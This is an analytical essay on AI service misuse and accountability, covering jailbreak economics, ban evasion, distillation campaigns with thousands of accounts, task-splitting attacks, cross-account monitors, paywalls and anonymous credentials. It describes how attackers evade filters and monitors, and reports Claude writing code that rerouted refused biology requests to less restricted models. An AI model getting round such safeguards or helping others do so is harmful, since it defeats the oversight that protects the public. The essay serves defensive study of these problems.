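Suppose p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failed attempt, and the attacker carries the lessons over to the next account. The attacker then needs about 12 attempts instead of 100, and about three accounts instead of 21. At $50 per account, the cost drops from $1,040 to about $160. For an attacker with one irreplaceable account, the chance of success rises from 4.8% to about 17%. Learning helps the attacker in both cases, but most attackers with one irreplaceable account still fail, because the provider often closes it before they have learned much.

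Learning matters even more when the attacker needs many answers. If each of ten answers were as hard to get as the first, the attacker would need about 199 accounts, or $9,950 at $50 each. If the first success instead revealed a method that worked 90% of the time from then on, the attacker would need about 21 accounts for all ten. Anthropic calls such a method a universal jailbreak.

Providers also learn, and retraining a filter on attacks they have stored lowers p again. Redwood proposes a way to get training examples without watching users. An automated system would read forums where people discuss jailbreaks, test the newest jailbreaks and turn them into training data for the filters, subject to human approval. This would only help against published methods, and Redwood notes that attackers could try to plant misleading examples.

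An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attacker has a 1% chance on each attempt, or that one attacker in 100 has a method that always works while the other 99 have methods that never do. In the second case, the successful attacker needs only one attempt and one account, and the others fail however many accounts they buy, so bans make no difference to who gets the harmful answer. A provider that sees only the total numbers of blocked and successful requests cannot distinguish these cases. If it can link requests to users, it can see whether the same few people succeed every time.

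### Deterrence

Observation can also affect how many people try to misuse AI. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. In his model, the number of offences a person commits depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and other factors, including their legal income and their willingness to break the law.

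For someone who is indifferent to risk, the deterrent is the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment. Suppose a company would lose $10,000 if its AI provider caught it sending phishing emails and sued. If the provider notices half of such violations and can identify the customer in a fifth of those cases, the probability of punishment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the expected penalty is $1,000. If the provider can identify the customer in only one of every 500 cases it notices, the expected penalty falls to $10. To restore the original deterrent, the provider would have to win $1,000,000 from each customer it identified, which is more than most could pay. If it can't identify any customers, the expected penalty is zero, however large the award would be.

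The same multiplication applies to bans and reputations. In the repeated-attempts example, the expected penalty for a failed attempt is d × c, which is $10 when accounts cost $50 and 20 cents when they cost $1. A marketing agency that has spent ten years winning clients has a lot to lose if a journalist connects it with fake reviews. An agency registered last week has little to lose, because it can close and reopen under another name.

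In Becker's model, whether detection matters more than punishment depends on how offenders feel about risk. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000 have the same expected cost, but the first deters people who dislike risk more, and the second deters people who enjoy risk more. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in US states in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the punishment. He inferred that offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments studied.

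Later research supports the importance of detection but explains it differently. *Deterrence* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that studies of increased police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, whereas making long prison sentences longer has at most a modest one. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, attributes this to criminals knowing little about the penalties for particular crimes, a simpler explanation than a taste for risk. It also reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, therefore treats the probability of apprehension as the relevant one. For an AI provider, this suggests that threatening users with harsher penalties would achieve less than improving the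 chance of connecting misuse with the person responsible.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Durlauf and Nagin find overwhelming evidence of substantial deterrent effects in a range of settings. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2025) agrees that perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in deterrence, but he describes the result as minor gains in compliance at a high cost and says that other approaches work as well or better. Both positions are compatible with the finding that detection deters more than severity, since that finding only compares the two. The research is also about police and prisons. Losing an account is a much milder penalty than arrest, and a state-backed group may not fear a foreign court. Detection probably also matters more than severity for AI services, but the size of the effect may differ.

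Tyler's emphasis on perception matters for services without a login, because their users may feel unobserved even if the provider stores and reads everything. The provider can then still detect misuse but deters less of it. NIJ reports that seeing a police officer influences a criminal more than a new law with higher penalties does, so a visible warning after a blocked request might restore some of the effect. But the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's findings that experienced offenders think punishment less likely than novices do, and that people's own success at avoiding capture affects how they judge the risk. If the same is true of AI misuse, the deterrent will weaken over time for people whose misuse goes unnoticed.

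Most users probably need no deterrent. Becker's third term accounts for such people, since it includes the effect of education on how law-abiding people are. Suppose that out of a million users, 999,000 would never try to misuse the service, even unobserved. Any increase in misuse after observation is lost would then come from the other 1,000.

Among those 1,000, however, the effects multiply. Suppose fear of detection keeps 800 from trying, and the remaining 200 can each spend $100 on accounts that cost $50. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.2 as before, each has a 9.4% chance of success, so about 19 succeed. If the provider can no longer identify anyone, but the filter and the model's refusal training are unchanged, all 1,000 try and accounts cost $1. Each attacker's chance then rises to 99.3%, so about 993 succeed.

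The fiftyfold increase is an extreme case because it assumes people keep trying until they succeed, which takes 100 attempts on average. If everyone gave up after 20 attempts, about 180 of the 1,000 would succeed, still nearly ten times as many as before.

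## What stops working when a hosted service cannot identify its users or see their requests?

When a provider cannot identify its users, refusal training and filters on single requests still work, but bans and usage limits become less effective because they apply to accounts, and one person can have several. If a service allows each account 50 free questions a day, someone with ten accounts can ask 500.

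### Coming back after a ban

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its automated monitoring flagged signs of possible violence and staff reviewed the account. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). In February 2026, the same user, aged 18, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to police figures reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

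After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had a second account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who sign up again, but it had missed this account. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened it or what its conversations contained. Since OpenAI found the account after learning the name, it probably carried identifying details that nobody had matched with the first.

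OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible some months before the letter. Reviewers now consider that a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the first account if it discovered it today. The company also promised to get better at detecting repeat violators, periodically review the thresholds of its automated monitoring, and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

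OpenAI banned the person's first account, but the person returned to the service with a second one. It is unclear whether linking the two accounts would have changed the outcome. OpenAI's reviewers had examined the first account and chosen not to call the police, so the problem at that point was their judgement of evidence they already had. Recognising that the second account belonged to the same person would at least have given them a reason to reconsider.

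### Thousands of accounts for one project

An organisation with money and staff can replace accounts routinely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

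The three companies allegedly reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic could still work out who was behind the campaigns because the accounts left traces outside the conversations. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and request metadata led to particular researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It also used IP addresses and reports from industry partners who had seen the same users.

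By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that knows accounts belong to one reseller may still not know which company is using them.

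The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The last column, calculated by dividing Anthropic's figures, is only a rough average because the accounts were probably not all active every day.

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 850 |
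| Zhipu, June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

A daily limit per account could have slowed the Alibaba campaign considerably, but six requests a day is light use for one person. The Moonshot requests also came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using its model, Kimi, but Moonshot passed their questions to Claude and kept some of the answers for training.

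Anthropic made all these attributions itself. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February announcement to argue for US export controls on chips. It has published its conclusions but not the account records behind them. Shared payment methods and matching staff profiles would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine them.

A more careful operator might leave no such traces, leaving the provider with only the requests to go on. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested how much requests reveal. Khilar developed a monitor on about a million real chatbot messages and tested it on 17 later weeks of traffic, after adding campaigns of 50 colluding accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor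 that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

Ordinary users also form groups. Students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send near-identical requests from several accounts. The monitor's threshold has to be set above the most distinctive harmless group in a typical week, so the monitor misses any campaign less distinctive than that. In one of Khilar's tests, harmless groups that ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts triggered the alarm as often as distillation did.

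Colluding accounts are also harder to detect on a large service. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the users in each test, but they would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. Khilar found no usable detector for shares of 2.5% or below. Linking some of the accounts through other sources would help a great deal. When 30% of the colluding accounts were already known, the monitor could identify 96% to 100% of the whole group, although this assumes the provider knows how large the campaign is and can set the threshold perfectly.

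Hiding also made the attack less effective. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. That may not apply to campaigns that relay real users' questions, as Moonshot allegedly did. Khilar thinks these may be undetectable to any monitor that has only the requests, because the requests can be statistically the same as everyone else's.

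### One account, many people

Many people can use a single account through a reseller. The orthopoxvirus grant application that Opus 5 drafted in about an hour came from such an account. According to Anthropic, the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It had been created shortly before with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through servers shared with a banned group of accounts.

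An account's history is much less useful when a reseller shares the account among a dozen strangers. One customer's suspicious requests count against all the others, and a ban cuts all of them off. The customer who caused the ban can then buy access from another reseller, whose account history doesn't include the earlier requests.

Stolen credentials can make a provider suspect the wrong party. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The key would have identified that company as the customer.

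A reseller can also get around a working filter. The developers of the platform behind the chikungunya application knew that Claude's refusals bothered the scientists they served, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again, using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

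The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They tested this before release with questions Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

When Claude refused, the scientists could still get answers from another model with weaker safeguards. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its write-ups, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. Anthropic's filter was therefore only as reliable as the users' description of their work, and the company could check that description only by comparing it with what it knew about the project.

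### Harm that no single request reveals

Some misuse is difficult to detect even when the provider reads every word. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a China-based app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money.

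Users who split a harmful task on purpose pose the same problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used AI to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants often do. A filter that blocked those requests would block honest applicants too.

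Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by dividing a task. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to make them more harmful. They kept 50 of the rewritten questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. A small model without safeguards then split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent these to a stronger model and combined the replies.

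GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly, because it refused almost all of them. The small model scored 45% by dividing the questions, and 51% after the researchers trained it to divide them better. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and choosing the right option is far easier than carrying out a biological project. The experiment shows that useful information gets past the refusals, but gives little evidence of how dangerous that information is.

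Filters that judged one request at a time did poorly on the parts. Brown and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Meta's filter model, Llama Guard, scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

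The researchers then judged each user as a whole. The detector kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and evaluated them together, so users couldn't hide harmful requests by sending many harmless ones in between. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard.

When one request in 100 was harmful and the detector had to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 13% of its flags were correct, up from 1.5% when it classified each request separately. A provider that banned everyone it flagged would still mostly ban innocent users. The method also requires a stable account for each user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch between accounts, but note that this costs money and may itself look suspicious.

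*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, describes a method that works across accounts. It groups similar incoming requests from all users, and a standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score. If enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts collect in one group, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack.

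To test this, the researchers built an automated attack that spread hacking exercises over many accounts. A standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor caught it about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompts across accounts. But the traffic was simulated, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage narrowed as the harmless share grew. On a real service that share would probably be much higher.

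### When the accounts cannot be linked

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. They might belong to one attacker, who will put the parts together on a private computer, or to three unrelated programmers. The provider receives the same requests either way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no analysis of the requests alone can distinguish the two cases, even if the provider knows exactly what each part can do.

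The provider can still stop the attack by refusing one necessary part to everybody, including the programmers. Suppose ordinary users make D requests for the part that is least in demand, and the provider will accept B wrongful refusals on average. If the attacker has one attempt and looks like everyone else, then even the best defence leaves a probability of success of

1 − B/D,

or zero once B reaches D. If 20 ordinary users want the part and the provider accepts ten wrongful refusals, the attack still succeeds half of the time.

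An anonymous attacker is easier to stop on a service where most other users have accounts, because the provider can give the part to established customers and refuse it to newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues examined, this stopped all single-attempt attacks while refusing about 0.8% of ordinary requests for the same functions. When the provider could not recognise any of its ordinary users either, the same protection required refusing 17.5% of those requests.

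Even in the favourable arrangement, the protection doesn't last if attackers can try again under new identities. With wrongful refusals limited to 1%, attackers' chance of success rose from zero to 37% with two attempts and to 92% with sixteen. Attackers learn from each refusal what gets blocked, but the provider never finds out whether it refused an attacker or a programmer.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on 91 synthetic hacking tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They set limits on wrongful refusals of 1% for these harmless requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and always with two. A hypothetical monitor given information on which accounts were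 pooling their answers would have stopped every attack without refusing anybody else.

One of the policies that failed was adapted from Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor. The results probably differ because the traffic did. Sun and colleagues included at least ten harmless requests for each part of an attack, whereas Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations. Neither study establishes how often ordinary users of a real service ask for the same things as attackers. Monitoring across accounts is likely to work best for unusual requests and worst for functions that many programmers need every day.

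### When the provider cannot read the conversations

A provider can also know who its customers are but be unable to review what they ask. Under a zero data retention agreement, it does not store the customer's requests and answers after processing them. Confidential computing, which uses the sealed hardware described earlier, hides conversations from the operator even while the model is answering. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want either arrangement, since nobody can steal a conversation from a provider that never stored it.

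The remaining protection depends on whether a filter still runs and what data the provider keeps afterwards. The table is based on how the safeguards work and does not describe particular companies.

| Safeguard | Zero retention, with a filter | Sealed hardware, with a filter inside | Sealed hardware, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works | Works |
| Blocking single requests | Works | Works | Fails |
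| Banning after repeated blocks | Works if the provider keeps a count | Works if the hardware reports a count | Fails |
| Recognising a divided project | Needs stored scores or summaries | Needs a memory inside the hardware | Fails |
| Investigation by staff | Account and payment records only | Account and payment records only | Account and payment records only |
| Retraining filters on missed attacks | Needs examples from elsewhere | Needs examples from elsewhere | No filter to retrain |

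A provider that doesn't store conversations can partly make up for this by counting blocked requests. It can then close an account after, for example, the fifth block, but staff can't check whether the blocks were justified. If a virologist appeals, staff have to rely on either the filter's decision or the virologist's explanation.

Methods for detecting divided projects need different amounts of data. The detector from the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues stores up to 30 full requests per user. Khilar's monitor uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a request is about. A provider could keep the embeddings and delete the text, although the embeddings would still reveal something about each user's interests. A provider might instead delete most conversations immediately and keep only those its filter flags, but it would lose the harmless-looking parts of a divided project.

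The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its customers' conversations. Anthropic does not explain how it still learned so much about them, but it reports that the developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, where Anthropic may have been able to read conversations. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely.

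The same report also shows that retention can expose customers' confidential data. Anthropic's investigators found internal documents and working passwords in customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed to Claude. One engineer had revealed code and login details from several large Chinese companies without knowing that Claude was involved. With zero retention on these accounts, Anthropic would not have had this material to examine, but it would also have known much less about the campaigns.

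A provider that cannot read conversations could still have noticed the Alibaba campaign at its peak from the volume of requests. But an account that spends an hour on one grant application would look to it like any other customer.

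## Can payment or identity checks restore accountability without ending privacy?

Charging for access protects a provider in three ways. The price discourages people who would misuse the service on a whim. The payment details may identify a real person. And a customer who values the account has something to lose if the provider closes it.

A subscription fee mainly deters casual users, because it is the same however much someone uses the service. At $8 a month, someone who wants a single humiliating picture of a classmate pays $8 for it, while someone who makes 400 pictures pays two cents each.

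The other two effects depend on whose money and whose account it is.

| How the user gets access | What the user pays | Where the payment leads | What a ban costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card in the user's own name | Full price | To the user, through the card company | The account, its history and any balance |
| Prepaid card bought with cash | Full price | At best to a shop and a date | The unspent balance |
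| Stolen card or key | Whatever the thief charges, perhaps nothing | To the victim | Almost nothing |
| Access through a reseller | The reseller's price | To the reseller | Unused credit with the reseller |

In the repeated-attempts example, an attacker who paid for each new account with a $20 prepaid card would spend about $420 on average to get one harmful answer. That is a real cost, but the provider would have closed about 20 accounts without learning who the attacker was.

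Criminals can also buy other people's payment details. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator who ran an online shop selling stolen card records and the cardholders' personal information. The operator continued to develop the shop with an AI key stolen from another company. They had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys and passwords that developers had left in it.

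### The Grok paywall

In January 2026, the social network X put part of its AI chatbot, Grok, behind a paywall in response to misuse. Users could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. From late December, people used this to undress women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimate that at least 41% were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted sexualized images of men and children, put the share at 65%. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which suggests more than 23,000 in total.

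On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. It had previously been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app stayed free, and NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* reports that users could still edit images on X itself without paying.

Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the days afterwards. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) and the accompanying report show that verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%.

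A poorly sourced estimate matches that calculation. Before the paywall, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over 24 hours. An unsigned summary on the news site The Gentle Light attributes a later figure of roughly 1,500 an hour to Oh, which would also be a 78% drop. Some of that drop could be due to people losing interest.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in AI Forensics' late December sample to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall probably doesn't explain this, because a price reduces the number of images but changes the sexualized share only if paying users ask for different things. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos people had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her already had paid verification. AI Forensics concludes that X had added other safeguards. On 14 January, X announced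 a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which, according to DW, applied to paying subscribers too.

Harmful output continued even then. Conger and colleagues found that a week after the announcement, Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website still let people make sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found that these could be far more explicit than the ones on X. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that in a think tank's mid-January analysis, the overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, reporters also got Grok to sexualize pictures of people after telling it that those people had not consented.

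The payment details probably didn't deter anyone. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder objects that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. The British domestic abuse charity Refuge conceded that the paywall might slightly reduce abuse and make it easier to trace, but said this was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction. The paywall also added less traceability than it might seem, because X could already see users making these requests in public, from accounts it could link and sometimes bill. Few of those users are likely to have expected a penalty.

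Regulators responded much better to the technical block than to the paywall. The UK prime minister's spokesperson called the paywall insulting to victims and said it turned making unlawful images into a "premium service". Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and three days later welcomed the technical measures. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced the new curbs, according to Reuters.

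Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no finding against X. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and may fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. Ofcom reports that Grok's developer still blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on that service after discussions with Ofcom. It says the developer later barred users with UK IP addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there.

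### Checking who the user is

An identity check can make an account much harder to replace than a payment does. In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. Verification required a person's government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A banned customer therefore had to wait or find another person's ID. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checked.

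Both companies also use checks to give some people more access than the public gets. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for people who defend computer systems. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. Approved users met fewer of the blocks that had interrupted legitimate security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities in their own software. OpenAI still monitored them for suspicious activity and prohibited stealing data or deploying malware. When it announced a more permissive cyber model that April, it warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention, because it cannot review their use.

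Anthropic opened a similar programme for security professionals in 2026, after adding filters that block high-risk cyber requests. It gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, including large software companies, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

In biology, the checks cover institutions as well as people. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life scientists alongside GPT-5 in 2025. The company said it would consider an applicant's biosafety controls, oversight and intended research. It planned to relax only the biological restrictions and to keep blocking help with weapons. Anthropic has allowed exemptions from its biological filters for vetted users since 2025.

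Neither company appears to have published a comparison of how often verified and unverified users misuse the same capabilities, which would show whether this works. The number of approved defenders shows only how large a programme is.

Checking an ID also reveals little about what its holder intends. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic banned in 2026 worked in a credible institution, and the customers of the chikungunya platform were real scientists. A check on the institution might have raised questions about both, but a passport check alone would have confirmed their identities. Verified accounts are worth more to a thief because they give more access. Providers therefore still need to see content after verifying users.

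Some people want identity checks for everyone. Baker (2026), in *Challenges for AI Misuse Prevention*, argues that bans fail without them. Baker also considers the AI companies' current standard too lax and online anonymity too harmful. The reseller cases support the point about bans, but they don't show how much privacy it justifies giving up, and Baker offers no measurements.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose stricter checks for more capable models. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. More capable research models would require registration, with identity checks that became stricter as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and the operator would record every use. A regulator or another independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability,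 autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The strictest tier indicated by any of these factors would apply, so a developer could not get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational.

This would spare most people an identity check, which is a large advantage, but it is hard to know which models are harmless. The bird flu project used models that Anthropic had thought safe enough for lighter safeguards. Toh and Jain acknowledge that tiers would not eliminate misuse, and their proposal has not been tested.

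### What banks have learned

Banks have checked their customers for decades, a practice they call "know your customer". They must usually establish a new customer's name, date of birth and address, watch for unusual transactions, and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

The checks are only as good as the least careful business that performs them. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that register companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify the owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. A criminal could have written to several firms and chosen the one with the weakest checks, much as a banned AI user can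 look for a less strict provider.

Criminals can also evade identity checks by using real people's accounts. Money mules let criminals use their bank accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes because a fraudster has deceived them. The bank has correctly identified the account holder, but someone else is directing the transactions.

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that anti-money-laundering rules intercept about 0.1% of criminal money and cost businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. These estimates are rough, since nobody knows exactly how much criminals earn. They also leave out the value of bank records in other investigations and, like counts of account bans, the crimes that people don't attempt because banking the proceeds is too difficult. Still, they suggest that an identity check can be expensive without being effective.

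AI companies have an advantage over banks in detecting misuse because they can read the request itself, unless they have agreed not to, while a bank may see only a transfer between two accounts. But AI companies may have fewer chances to catch someone, because a launderer needs to move money repeatedly, while a person seeking dangerous information may need only a few good answers.

### What anonymity protects

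People have ordinary reasons for not wanting their name attached to a question. A patient may ask about an infection or an abortion before telling anyone else. In a US survey that Agaku and colleagues analysed in 2014, 12.3% of adults had at some point withheld information from a healthcare provider because of security concerns. Those providers had a duty of confidentiality, which AI companies generally don't have.

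Being identified can send journalists and dissidents to prison. In 2004, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities account information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years. A company usually has to obey the courts of the countries where it operates, so names it collects for safety reasons can be obtained for other purposes too.

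Surveillance can also change what people read. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views dropped abruptly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the method, and the earlier upward trend turned into a decline. Other events may have contributed, and page views don't identify who stayed away. Still, it is hard to think of a benign reason for so many people to lose interest in the same month. Reading these articles is legal, and most of those readers presumably had nothing to hide.

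AI conversations are likely to be more revealing than a list of articles, since people explain their circumstances to get a better answer. Outsiders can also obtain these conversations. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

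Collecting identity documents also creates a risk that they will be stolen. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers who had compromised an outside contractor might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos. Many had submitted the photos to prove their age. Users can't change their face or date of birth after a breach as easily as they can change a password.

Some people cannot pass an identity check. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries. Others have documents that a foreign verification company doesn't accept, or that no longer match their name or appearance.

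From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from two popular services run by the same company. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding no significant fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites. Posting an insult is different from planning an attack with AI, but stolen records and moves to less strict services would be problems for AI identity checks too.

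The case for anonymity is strongest for everyday questions and weakest for capabilities that few people need and that could do great damage. A virologist who wants help with a dangerous pathogen already works under a licence and a safety committee, so having to show an ID adds little burden. The same requirement may lead a frightened teenager to end the conversation.

### How a ban can hold without a name

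A provider can enforce a ban without knowing who the banned person is, as long as it can recognise them when they return. Cryptographers have developed credentials that make this possible, and Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose using them to show that an online account belongs to a real person.

They require an issuer to give each person at most one credential. They also require that a person can use it under a different pseudonym at each service, without the issuer or the services being able to connect the pseudonyms. The issuer could be, for example, a government or a private organisation that people trust.

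1. The user's phone chooses a long random number, x, and keeps it secret.
2. The issuer checks the user's passport, makes sure that this person has no credential yet, and signs x without seeing it. This is called a blind signature. The cryptographer David Chaum compared it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the document inside.
3. When the user signs up to an AI service S, the phone calculates a pseudonym, P(S) = H(S)^x. H is a public function that turns the name of the service into a number. The calculation takes place in a kind of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working back to x is practically impossible.
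4. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the issuer has signed the x behind this pseudonym but reveals nothing else about it.
5. The service stores P(S) with the account. If it bans the user, it puts P(S) on a list and refuses anyone who presents it again.

A toy example shows why a user's pseudonym stays the same within one service but differs between services. Suppose the secret x is 5, and H gives 4 for service S and 9 for service T. The phone raises each number to the power x and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The user's pseudonym at S is the remainder of 4^5, which is 12. At T it is the remainder of 9^5, which is 8. A new email address or bank card changes neither. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible x, but a real secret would have more than 70 digits.

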